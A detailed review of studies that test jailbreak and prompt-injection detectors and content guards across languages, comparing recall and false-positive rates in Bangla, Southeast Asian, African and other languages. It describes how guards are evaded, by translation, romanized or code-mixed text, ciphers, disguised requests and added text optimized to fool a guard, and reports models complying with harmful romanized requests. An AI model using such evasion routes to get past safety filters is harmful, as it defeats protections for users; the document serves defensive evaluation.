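These figures pool English and Bangla. To compare the two languages, Muhtadi and Tazwar use a parity score, which is one minus the absolute difference between the English and Bangla F1. It is 0.948 for the hybrid and 0.932 for the language model alone, so the F1 scores differ by 0.052 and 0.068. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that parity does not measure how well a detector works, and the DeBERTa model that flags everything scores 0.998. A difference of 0.05 is also large on this test set, where the useful range of F1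 runs only from 0.83 to 1. Without recall and false-positive rates for each language, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from missed attacks or from false alarms.

The study's texts also limit its findings. The attack categories differ between training and testing, but the same process generated all the texts from the same family of templates. Character counts alone give an F1 of 0.77, which Muhtadi and Tazwar take as a sign that the templates leave telltale wording. As in Meta's benchmark, machine translation could make the attacks easier or harder to spot. The study includes no attacks written by a Bangla speaker and none in romanized Bangla. It also compares only models that Muhtadi and Tazwar ran or trained themselves, so it does not show how Prompt Guard would do on the same texts.

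They then tested how well the hybrid protects seven models. When the detector flags a document, the application adds a warning in English and Bangla to the model's instructions instead of blocking the document. On average, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The drop may be smaller in Bangla because the detector flagged fewer attacks or because the warning had less effect on the models.

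Qwen3.5-9B benefited most from the detector. Its attack success rate fell from 41.1% to 10.7% in English and from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bangla. Muhtadi and Tazwar suspect that some Bangla attacks got past the detector. But the share of attacked cases in which the model both resisted the injection and finished the user's task also fell, from 19% to 2%, so some of the apparent protection may come from the model failing to complete tasks.

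### Ten languages, judged by the answers

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, cover more languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They took 720 harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested them on six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. They sent each request on its own and with two types of jailbreak, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that wraps it in a fixed adversarial prompt. GPT-4o labelled the answers as safe, unsafe or invalid. Native speakers checked a sample of 100 answers in every language except Swahili, for which the team had not yet found an annotator.

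One of Atil and colleagues' two defences is self-verification, in which the protected model is prompted to check its own answer for harm. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer under the adversarial prompt. The "after" columns are calculated from the published relative change.

| Language | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after |
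|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0% | 0.5% | 47.5% | 84.5% |
| German | 30.5% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 3.0% | 77.0% | 45.5% |
| Bengali | 82.0% | 25.0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 37.5% | 3.5% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Telugu | 38.5% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 82.0% |

Self-verification nearly eliminates unsafe answers from GPT-4o in most of these languages, but it makes Llama considerably less safe in English. The exception for GPT-4o is Bengali, where it still answers a quarter of requests unsafely. Across all the models and languages, unsafe rates before and after self-verification are strongly correlated (0.88), so the languages that start out less safe mostly stay that way. The model doing the checking seems to matter at least as much as the language.

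The other defence is a small classifier that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. An embedding model turns the answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which one or two further layers then classify. Atil and colleagues trained the classifier on the smaller Qwen model's answers to plain HarmBench requests, then tested 18 variants on the other answers. The best F1 scores were 0.87 on answers to the logic jailbreak and 0.89 on those to the adversarial prompt, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests.

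The low share of unsafe answers probably explains much of the last figure, which Atil and colleagues attribute to a failure to generalize to other models. Averaged over models and languages, about 15% of those plain requests got an unsafe answer, compared with 47% under the logic jailbreak, and a smaller share of unsafe texts lowers F1 by itself. The jailbreak scores may also overstate the classifier's performance, since it had already trained on answers to many of the same requests.

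The languages these classifiers handled best and worst changed from one variant to the next. On answers to the adversarial prompt, the classifiers did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in the other languages. The user's request, placed before the answer, was the only extra information that reliably helped every embedding model.

This is encouraging for output guards, but it is weak evidence about attack detectors, because a classifier that judges answers only has to recognize a harmful answer, not a jailbreak. Such a classifier would also miss many prompt injections. If a planted instruction makes an assistant forward a private email, the assistant's reply to the user may contain nothing harmful.

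### An unsupported claim about Prompt Guard

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, state that the first Prompt Guard loses its effectiveness on translated queries. They cite a 2024 conference paper by Shen and colleagues, which does not seem to be the missing independent test. The paper appears to predate Meta's release of Prompt Guard, and elsewhere in their article Alanova and colleagues describe it as a study of protected models, examining whether those trained to refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages.

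The paper's own experiments don't test the claim either. The paper proposes a different kind of filter, which compares a query with known English jailbreaks, and uses Prompt Guard only to help clean the list of English examples. The claim may well be right, but recall fell by only six points in Meta's own test, which is far from showing that the guard no longer works.

### Languages and detectors without a test

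Nobody outside Meta seems to have published a test of Prompt Guard 2 by language. In *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, Johnnyagah describes a fine-tuned version of the model that handled some German, French and Spanish cases, but warns that coverage outside English "was not systematically evaluated". Other developers publish separate results for each language. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), for example, claims detection rates above 96% in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, but this is also a developer's test of its own product.

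Tests of attack detectors are scarcest for low-resource languages. The tests by Li and colleagues and by Muhtadi and Tazwar together cover six languages besides English. Bangla probably has the least training text of the six, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* classifies even Bangla as mid-resource. There seem to be no comparable tests in Swahili, Zulu or Yoruba.

Results for content guards can't substitute for the missing tests of attack detectors. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a small Granite Guardian model flagged every Farsi prompt about fraud and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. But these prompts are harmful requests, not injections. The figures also come without a false-positive rate, and a guard that flagged all Farsi text would score at least as well.

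Translating an existing English test set is the easiest way to test a detector in other languages, but the attacks may not work as well once translated. In a small test reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers took injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0 and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. 74% of the injections became less successful, though some of the weaker ones became more successful, especially in Chinese. A careful tester would therefore check whether each translated attack works on the model the detector protects before counting the detector's misses.

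Attacks collected from real websites avoid this problem. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 38,675 web pages containing injections, including 32,187 with injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live sites. It records the languages of the page and the injection separately. In 24.4% of cases the two have no language in common, most often because an English injection appears on a page in another language. A detector for web pages therefore has to find English attacks inside non-English text as well as attacks written in other languages. The paper tests 16 general-purpose and specialized models on the collection, but not Prompt Guard, and does not break down its main results by language.

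English injections appear on 34,457 of the pages, about 89%, and there are none in Bengali, Amharic or Nepali. These counts are weak evidence of how often attackers use other languages, because Chen and colleagues drew their candidates only from pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted on which pages to keep. A Nepali injection that the classifier missed and that matched none of the patterns could not have entered the collection.

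## Benchmarks of content guards across languages

Researchers have tested content guards in many more languages than attack detectors. The guards' scores depend on where the texts came from and what the testers counted as unsafe, and these choices can matter as much as the language.

### Nine languages of Southeast Asia

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) tested guards in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They collected 29,604 English prompts and translated them with Google Translate. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the plainly harmful ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They made the jailbreaks by rewriting harmful requests from four other datasets in nine known attack styles, including role play, ciphers and disguises as programming tasks. The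 table shows each guard's recall.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Shan and Yang report that the recall of Llama Guard 3 8B falls from 58.8% on plain English prompts to 41.0% on jailbreaks in ten languages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the attack style and the underlying requests also change, and a tenth of the jailbreaks are in English. A reader would need the guard's recall on the English jailbreaks alone, which the paper doesn't report.

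The middle column shows the effect of language more clearly because it contains translations of the prompts in the first column. Recall is 9 points lower on these translations than on the English prompts. It falls another 9 points on multilingual jailbreaks, so language seems to account for roughly half of the 18-point drop. For OpenAI's service, language accounts for 30 points of a 38-point drop.

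The jailbreak scores also depend on how Google Translate rendered the attacks. One attack style puts the request into Zulu and another scrambles its letters with a cipher, and a translation tool may change either one substantially. To guard against bad translations, Shan and Yang use the same tool throughout, which makes the errors consistent but doesn't remove them.

The smaller Llama Guard had a recall of 45% in every language, but it was no better than guessing at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its precision of 36% on the whole test set implies that it also flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts. The larger version flagged only about 1% of them.

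Shan and Yang's own guard, SEALGuard, reached 97% recall and 99% precision. They built it from SeaLLM, a seven-billion-parameter language model for Southeast Asian languages, by training a small set of added weights on 5% of the prompts in all ten languages. Before this training, SeaLLM caught only 15% of the unsafe prompts.

These results probably overstate SEALGuard's performance. Its training and test prompts come from the same datasets and use the same nine attack styles. All the harmless prompts come from Alpaca and none of the harmful ones do, so a classifier could score well partly by learning to tell the datasets apart. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of SEALGuard did almost as well, which also suggests that the test is easy for a model trained on this data.

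### Seventeen languages in PolyGuardPrompts

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced PolyGuardPrompts, a test that several later papers use. It contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 17 languages. Eleven are European (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Polish, Czech and Russian), and the other six are Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The items come from the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English collection of labelled exchanges between people and language models. GPT-4o translated each item, checked the translation for errors and revised it. Each translation keeps the safety label of the English original.

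Kumar and colleagues asked speakers of the 16 other languages to check 50 items per language, drawn from both their training and test data. The speakers scored the translations 81 out of 100 on average, with Japanese lowest at 76. They also judged whether the English and translated versions were harmful, and the majority verdicts on the two versions nearly always matched. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.94 and was 0.76 in Japanese.

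Individual annotators agreed with each other much less. Their alpha on the English versions ranged from 0.34 to 0.48, depending on the group. Translation therefore seems to have changed few labels. But many of the labels are debatable in any language, and no guard can be expected to match all of them.

On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.68, and PolyGuard, the best model Kumar and colleagues trained, has 0.87. PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because about three quarters of its 1.91 million training examples are translations from the training portion of WildGuardMix.

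Kumar and colleagues give separate English scores for four benchmarks, but not for PolyGuardPrompts. RTP-LX contains toxic text in many languages. The second benchmark is OpenAI's English moderation dataset with machine translations. MultiJail and XSafety contain requests meant to draw unsafe answers from language models. Each cell of the table shows the F1 in English, followed by the F1 in the other languages.

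| Guard | RTP-LX | OpenAI's dataset | MultiJail | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.26 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.59 | 0.91, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.35 |
| MD Judge | 0.85, 0.39 | 0.80, 0.61 | 0.91, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.17 |
| DuoGuard | 0.92, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.49 | 0.89, 0.42 | 0.61, 0.26 |
| PolyGuard | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.35 |

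On the first three benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 loses only 2 to 5 points outside English, while MD Judge and DuoGuard lose 18 to 53. A developer who compared only English scores on RTP-LX and MultiJail would choose either of them over Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard 3 scores almost twice as high on MultiJail in other languages.

XSafety is different because every guard in the table loses at least 31 points, including PolyGuard, which was built for other languages. Part of the drop may come from how the prompts were labeled. Some XSafety prompts are harmless in themselves, so Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which ones to count as unsafe. If it counted a smaller share as unsafe in the other languages, that alone would lower F1 there.

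### How Llama Guard 3 fails

An F1 score doesn't show whether a guard misses attacks or raises false alarms. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ant Group on a new guard, reports precision and recall separately for PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 95.7%, so nearly all the prompts it flags are unsafe, but its recall is 58.1%, so it misses 42% of the unsafe prompts. On RTP-LX its precision is also about 95%, but its recall is only 29.4%.

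The two precision figures are not directly comparable because the datasets contain different shares of unsafe prompts. The published accuracy figures imply that the share is 43% in PolyGuardPrompts and 75% in RTP-LX. These shares also make it possible to calculate the false-positive rates, which Bai and colleagues don't report.

| Guard | Recall, PolyGuardPrompts | Implied false-positive rate | Recall, RTP-LX | Implied false-positive rate |
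|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34% | 2% | 27% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 2% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% | 3% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87% | 9% | 83% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian | 79% | 15% | 93% | 61% |
| SingGuard 8B | 89% | 10% | 86% | 19% |

Granite Guardian has the second-highest F1 on RTP-LX among the guards in this table, at 0.88, but it reaches that score by flagging 61% of the harmless texts. These false positives barely lower F1 when three quarters of the texts are unsafe, but they would make the guard unusable in ordinary traffic.

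The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model under two settings. The model labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. The strict setting treats controversial texts as unsafe, while the loose setting lets them pass. Switching from the loose to the strict setting raises recall on RTP-LX from 35% to 83%, so the model did detect a possible problem in much of the text that the loose setting misses. Llama Guard 3 may miss some toxic text for a similar reason, since a crude insult can be toxic without falling under the harms the model is meant to detect.

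The English scores from Kumar and colleagues support this explanation. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.49 on RTP-LX in English and 0.45 in the other languages, so its poor performance on this benchmark, including the recall of 29.4%, is mostly not due to language.

Bai and colleagues also report scores on WildGuardMix, the English collection from which Kumar and colleagues made PolyGuardPrompts, so results on the two can be roughly compared. Llama Guard 3's F1 falls from 0.77 on WildGuardMix to 0.72 on PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. WildGuard, which was trained mainly on English, falls from 0.89 to 0.77. Qwen3Guard in its strict setting barely changes, from 0.89 to 0.88. Granite Guardian improves from 0.69 to 0.80, which is hard to explain by language and suggests that the two test runs differed in some other way.

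Llama Guard 3 scores 0.70 on responses in the English collection and 0.72 on those in the multilingual one. These results don't show the pattern in Meta's own tests, where the loss outside English was larger on responses than on prompts.

SingGuard has the best average F1 on both prompts and responses in the multilingual tests. Its developers chose the benchmarks and trained it on the training portions of some of the same datasets. Even so, its recall on RTP-LX is 86%, but it also flags about a fifth of the harmless texts, so no guard in the table combines high recall on that benchmark with a low false-positive rate.

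### Test data written from local regulations

Tests translated from English carry over their writers' ideas of harm. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by starting from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote prompts in that language that break or respect the rules. The benchmark has about 20,000 test items in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and two varieties of French.

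The prompts come in three levels of difficulty. The basic ones break a rule fairly openly. The refined ones hide the same aim in a professional or bureaucratic request that refers to local institutions. The third level takes the refined prompts and adds text that Zhao and colleagues optimized to fool a small version of PolyGuard. The basic and refined levels also include harmless prompts that mention the same sensitive subjects. A separate set of responses tests whether a guard can judge answers.

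| Guard | Recall, basic | Recall, refined | Recall, with added attack | Recall, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 72% | 43% | 44% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% | 97% | 92% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3's recall falls from 34% on the basic prompts to 3% on the refined ones. Both levels use the same languages, so the disguise in the refined prompts must explain most of the drop. The low recall on the basic prompts probably has more to do with subject matter than with language. Many of BabelSafe's rules concern duties of AI developers, such as keeping records, arranging human oversight or telling people that content is AI-generated. A request for help in hiding such a notice breaks one of these rules, but Llama Guard checks prompts against a fixed list of general harms that doesn't clearly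 cover it, so the model may miss the request even in English.

Unlike the Llama Guards, the other two guards in the table received the relevant rule with each item. These were BabelGuard, which Zhao and colleagues trained, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy. BabelGuard had also seen prompts built from the same rules and templates during training. Even with these advantages, it caught only half of the unsafe responses, which were not part of its training data.

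The labels for the responses are also less certain. Five language models labelled every item, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Individual native speakers who labelled a sample agreed with 88% of the models' labels for basic prompts but only 73% of those for responses. Agreement varied little between languages, so there is no sign that the labels are much worse in any one of them.

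Avoiding translation prevents mistranslated items and lets the test cover local institutions and rules. The language may still be unnatural, because a language model wrote the texts and people checked only samples. Scores are also harder to compare between languages than they would be with a parallel test set. The Chinese items test 157 rules from five documents, while the Turkish items test 10 rules from a draft bill, so if a guard does worse in Turkish than in Chinese, the cause could be the language or the rules.

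### The same guard in different papers

Zhao and colleagues also ran the guards on existing multilingual benchmarks. Their results for Llama Guard 3 overlap with those of the two earlier papers, so comparing them shows how much a guard's F1 depends on who runs the test.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, Kumar and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Bai and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Zhao and colleagues | Llama Guard 4, Zhao and colleagues |
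|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| RTP-LX | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| MultiJail | 0.78 | – | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| XSafety | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | 0.22 |

On RTP-LX and MultiJail, one guard's scores differ by 15 points or more between papers, which is larger than most of the drops from English to other languages that Kumar and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3. The testers may have drawn different samples or used different thresholds for unsafe text. For example, Kumar and colleagues counted any RTP-LX text with a toxicity score above 1 as unsafe, and their figures for RTP-LX, MultiJail and XSafety leave out English. A score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a guard tested in another.

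Scores are safer to compare within one paper than across papers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 on every benchmark in the table and on both parts of a dataset from NVIDIA. It is slightly ahead only on CSRT, a set of mixed-language requests. This fits Meta's figures for unsafe responses, in which the newer guard gained recall in English but lost a little in other languages. Developers whose users write in languages other than English have little reason to expect the upgrade to screen text better.

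BabelGuard has the highest average F1 on these existing benchmarks, 0.82, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard. But Zhao and colleagues trained BabelGuard partly on examples from PolyGuard's and NVIDIA's datasets, which also supply part of the test. On the other four benchmarks, where neither the rules nor the training data favour BabelGuard, it averages 0.77 and PolyGuard 0.75.

### Averages, bad translations and missing languages

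Most of these scores combine many languages and, like Meta's averages, can hide a language in which a guard does much worse. Kumar and colleagues found large differences in recall between separate collections of toxic text that the company Patronus AI had used to test Llama Guard 3.

| Guard | English | Portuguese | Thai | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 54% | 12% | 10% |
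| DuoGuard | 94% | 74% | 9% | 1% |
| PolyGuard | 85% | 84% | 46% | 65% |
| Google's moderation service | 95% | 98% | 42% | 87% |

Thai is one of the eight languages Meta lists for Llama Guard 3, but the guard caught only about one in nine toxic Thai texts. The collections are not translations of each other, and the Thai one consists of tweets, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text. Google's service also does much worse on the Thai collection than on the others. In Ukrainian, however, Google's service and PolyGuard caught most of what Llama Guard 3 and DuoGuard missed, so those texts could be recognized. Ukrainian is not among PolyGuard's listed training languages, but training on Russian, Polish and Czech may have helped.

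The quality of a translated test can vary just as sharply. To choose a translation model for their training data, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade trial translations of 1,725 prompts. It rated 23% of NLLB's Chinese translations as bad, compared with 9% of Tower's. In Hindi, which Tower doesn't support, it rated 98% of Tower's translations as bad and 4% of NLLB's. A tester who had used Tower for every language would have wrongly concluded that guards fail badly in Hindi, when the prompts no longer made sense.

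Such errors are most likely in languages with little training text, where good translation models are also scarce. Kumar and colleagues say they left out low-resource languages for this reason. PolyGuardPrompts, BabelSafe and Shan and Yang's test together cover 25 languages. Of these, Khmer, Lao and Burmese probably have the least training text, and they appear only in Shan and Yang's test, which relies on Google Translate without human checks. None of the three benchmarks includes Bangla, Swahili, Yoruba or Zulu.

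### African languages and harms defined by local experts

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this gap with a benchmark in ten low-resource African languages. The team built multi-turn conversations between a user and an AI agent from experts' questions about social, political and personal situations in African communities. Each conversation comes with a safety policy and a label for whether the agent's answer complies with it.

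The written policy matters because a general list of harms can omit something that local experts consider dangerous. A guard that reads the policy has a fair chance of recognizing such a harm, while one with fixed categories may miss it in any language. Low recall on this kind of test can therefore come from poor understanding of the language, the policy or the local situation. To separate these causes, a tester would need to run the same conversations and policies in English too.

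*AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on safety and refusals in African languages, cites a jailbreak benchmark, TukaBench (Akinode et al., 2026).

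## Paired tests of scripts and mixed-language text

In a paired test, a guard receives the same request several times, and only the written form changes. If the guard flags the request in one form and passes it in another, the subject and the wording can't be the reason. Hassan and Hossain's unpaired test of six written forms of Bangla used different prompts for each form, so a higher miss rate in one form could mean that its prompts are harder. Kabir and colleagues built BanglaShield, a set of Bangla prompts and a classifier of the same name, to avoid this problem.

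Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. One of the language models that Kabir and colleagues asked to rate the severity of prompts was GPT-4.1 mini. Its accuracy on 2,049 prompts fell from 47.0% to 44.6% when they replaced some of the Bangla words with words from another language. With two separate sets of prompts of this size, sampling alone could easily produce a gap of up to 3 points. But the prompts are the same, so it is possible to count how many changed sides. About 102 went from right to wrong and 53 from wrong to right. If mixing made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, which uses only these changed cases, gives

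(|102 − 53| − 1)² ÷ (102 + 53) ≈ 14.9,

far above 3.84, the value that chance alone exceeds one time in twenty.

### One Bangla prompt in three forms

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and set 2,049 aside for testing. They kept all forms of a prompt on the same side of the split, so that no classifier would be tested on a request it had trained on in another form. Each prompt has one of four labels. In the test set, 698 prompts are "Safe". Another 314 are "Offensive", which means they contain insults or discrimination but don't ask for harmful help. The other 1,037 do ask for harmful help, and are labeled "Harmful" (538) or "Severe" (499) depending on the risk.

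The first form is the original text in Bangla script. For the romanized form, a translation model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-mixed form, software translated the whole prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the words of the two versions, and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their translations. The inserted words keep their own script, but most of the prompt stays in Bangla script.

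Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and IndicGuard, the three guards in the test, are content guards. Only IndicGuard's developers claim to cover Bangla. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety data they had translated into ten Indian languages with Google Translate. They report an F1 of 0.878 on Bangla prompts. Google Translate writes Bangla in Bangla script, so the training data probably contains little or no romanized Bangla.

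### What happens to the three guards

| Guard | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, code-mixed | Miss rate, romanized | False-positive rate, Bangla script | False-positive rate, code-mixed | False-positive rate, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

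Romanization roughly doubles the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Code-mixing raises the miss rate of every guard by only two to three percentage points and barely affects false positives.

On romanized text, PolyGuard misses more unsafe prompts and also flags more harmless ones, so a different threshold can't restore its performance. IndicGuard misses twice as many unsafe prompts on romanized text but flags fewer harmless ones. This may be partly because it gives romanized text lower risk scores overall, so a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. Llama Guard 3 flags more unsafe and more harmless prompts when they are romanized.

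Recall minus the false-positive rate roughly measures how well a guard separates unsafe from harmless text, since a guard that flagged prompts at random would score zero. Romanization lowers this score from 65 points to 34 for PolyGuard, from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard and from 42 to 28 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3's score falls the least but is the lowest in both scripts. Because the score still falls, the guard's lower miss rate doesn't mean that it classifies romanized Bangla better than Bangla script.

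These miss rates include "Offensive" prompts, which Kabir and colleagues expect an assistant to answer, so a guard for harmful requests could reasonably let them through. Without those prompts, the published detection rates imply that romanization raises the miss rate from 31% to 57% for PolyGuard and from 28% to 61% for IndicGuard, and lowers it from 52% to 46% for Llama Guard 3. The pattern is the same, so the treatment of insults doesn't explain it. Even among the "Severe" prompts, PolyGuard's miss rate rises from 16% to 45% and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%.

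A more serious concern is that Kabir and colleagues did not assess each prompt but assigned labels by fixed rules, based on the categories in the original datasets. For instance, they labelled every prompt in the "Mental Health" and "Role Play Instruction" categories of the dataset XSafety as "Harmful". XSafety supplies 280 of the 538 "Harmful" test prompts, and some of its prompts are harmless in themselves, so some of the misses in the table are probably correct decisions. These errors affect the miss rates themselves more than the differences between the three forms, because a mislabelled prompt is mislabelled in every form.

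The false-positive rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. Of the 698 harmless prompts, 576 are negative product reviews that Kabir and colleagues used a handful of templates to turn into customer support requests. These requests are easy to recognize as harmless and contain few of the sensitive subjects that tend to trigger false alarms. IndicGuard still flags 10.6% of the harmless prompts in Bangla script. Bramhecha and colleagues had reported no false alarms on XSTest, which combines harmless prompts that sound dangerous with dangerous counterparts. But their percentages are consistent with only one of the 450 prompts having been counted as safe, so the result is almost no evidence of a low false-positive rate.

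An average can also hide how much a guard's decisions change between forms of the same prompt. Llama Guard 3 classifies only 44.7% of the prompts correctly in all three forms, although its accuracy is similar in Bangla script (61.9%) and romanized form (59.1%). It therefore judges at least 14% of the prompts correctly in romanized form but wrongly in another form. An attacker who can try several spellings of a request benefits from these changes even when the average miss rate stays the same.

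Romanization affects some models more than others. Kabir and colleagues also asked six general-purpose language models to classify the prompts. The models labelled an average of 47.0% of the unsafe prompts "Safe" in Bangla script and 63.4% when romanized. For Command A+, a model from Cohere, the share rose from 49.2% to 87.8%, but for Gemma 4 31B it only rose from 47.4% to 49.1%. So the romanized prompts still contain most of the information Gemma used to classify the originals, although it missed nearly half of the unsafe prompts in both scripts.

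The corpus provides little evidence about attack detectors. It includes XSafety's prompts for goal hijacking and prompt leaking, but Kabir and colleagues grouped them with everything else under "Harmful" and tested no attack detectors.

### Harmful answers with a guard in front

Kabir and colleagues then measured how often a harmful prompt both passed the guard and got a compliant answer. They sent the 1,351 unsafe prompts to the six language models in all three forms, and other language models judged the answers. The table gives the share of "Harmful" and "Severe" prompts that passed the guard and got a compliant answer, averaged over the six models.

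| Filter | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| The model's own classification | 30.2% | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5% | 27.8% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 19.6% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.5% | 16.6% | 22.6% |

PolyGuard reduces harmful compliance from 35.8% to 19.6% in Bangla script, a relative drop of 45%, and from 34.0% to 22.5% in romanized text, a relative drop of 34%. Llama Guard 3 has the lowest harmful compliance rate on romanized text, but only because it flags so much of it, including harmless prompts.

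Romanization nearly doubles PolyGuard's miss rate, but the share of harmful prompts that it misses and the models then comply with rises by only 3 percentage points. The rise is small because the guard and the models already tend to fail on the same prompts in Bangla script. The published figures imply that, in that script, the models complied with 63% of the harmful prompts that PolyGuard missed but only 24% of those it flagged. Many of the missed prompts are probably mild or badly labelled, which would explain why the models often complied with them too. In romanized text, PolyGuard also misses many prompts that the models refuse or misread, so they comply with only 39% of what it misses.

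PolyGuard misses 31% of the harmful prompts in Bangla script, and the models comply with 35.8% of all harmful prompts. Multiplying these averages would suggest that 11% of harmful prompts both get past PolyGuard and get a compliant response, but the measured rate is 19.6%.

The average over six models also conceals two opposite trends.

| Model | No guard, Bangla script | No guard, romanized | PolyGuard, Bangla script | PolyGuard, romanized |
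|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 18.9% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 11.5% |

Four of the models comply more often with romanized requests. With PolyGuard in front of them, romanization raises their harmful compliance by 4 to 12 points. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused a question about poisoning a fox when it was written in Bangla script or code-mixed, but answered the romanized version. Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model specialized in Bangla, comply less often with romanized requests. They also gave suitable answers to only 25% and 33% of the romanized "Offensive" prompts, compared with 71% and 76% in Bangla script, so they probably didn't understand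 the text. For a developer who uses GPT-4.1 mini, romanization is a much bigger problem than the average suggests.

*IndicJR* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark in 12 South Asian languages, supports the idea that romanization can protect a model by making attacks harder for it to interpret. Across 12 language models, jailbreaks succeeded less often on average in romanized or mixed script than in the language's usual script. The drop was about 43 percentage points in Urdu and 23 in Tamil. These tests required answers in a fixed data format, so the effect may differ in ordinary conversation.

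The compliance figures are less certain than the miss rates. Two language models judged each answer, and they agreed only 48% of the time on whether it complied. A third model settled the disputes, so the results depend largely on what that model counted as compliance. Kabir and colleagues say that the judges mainly differed over partial answers and redirections. Only 5 to 22% of the answers to "Harmful" and "Severe" prompts gave material or direct help, which is well below most of the unguarded compliance rates in the table.

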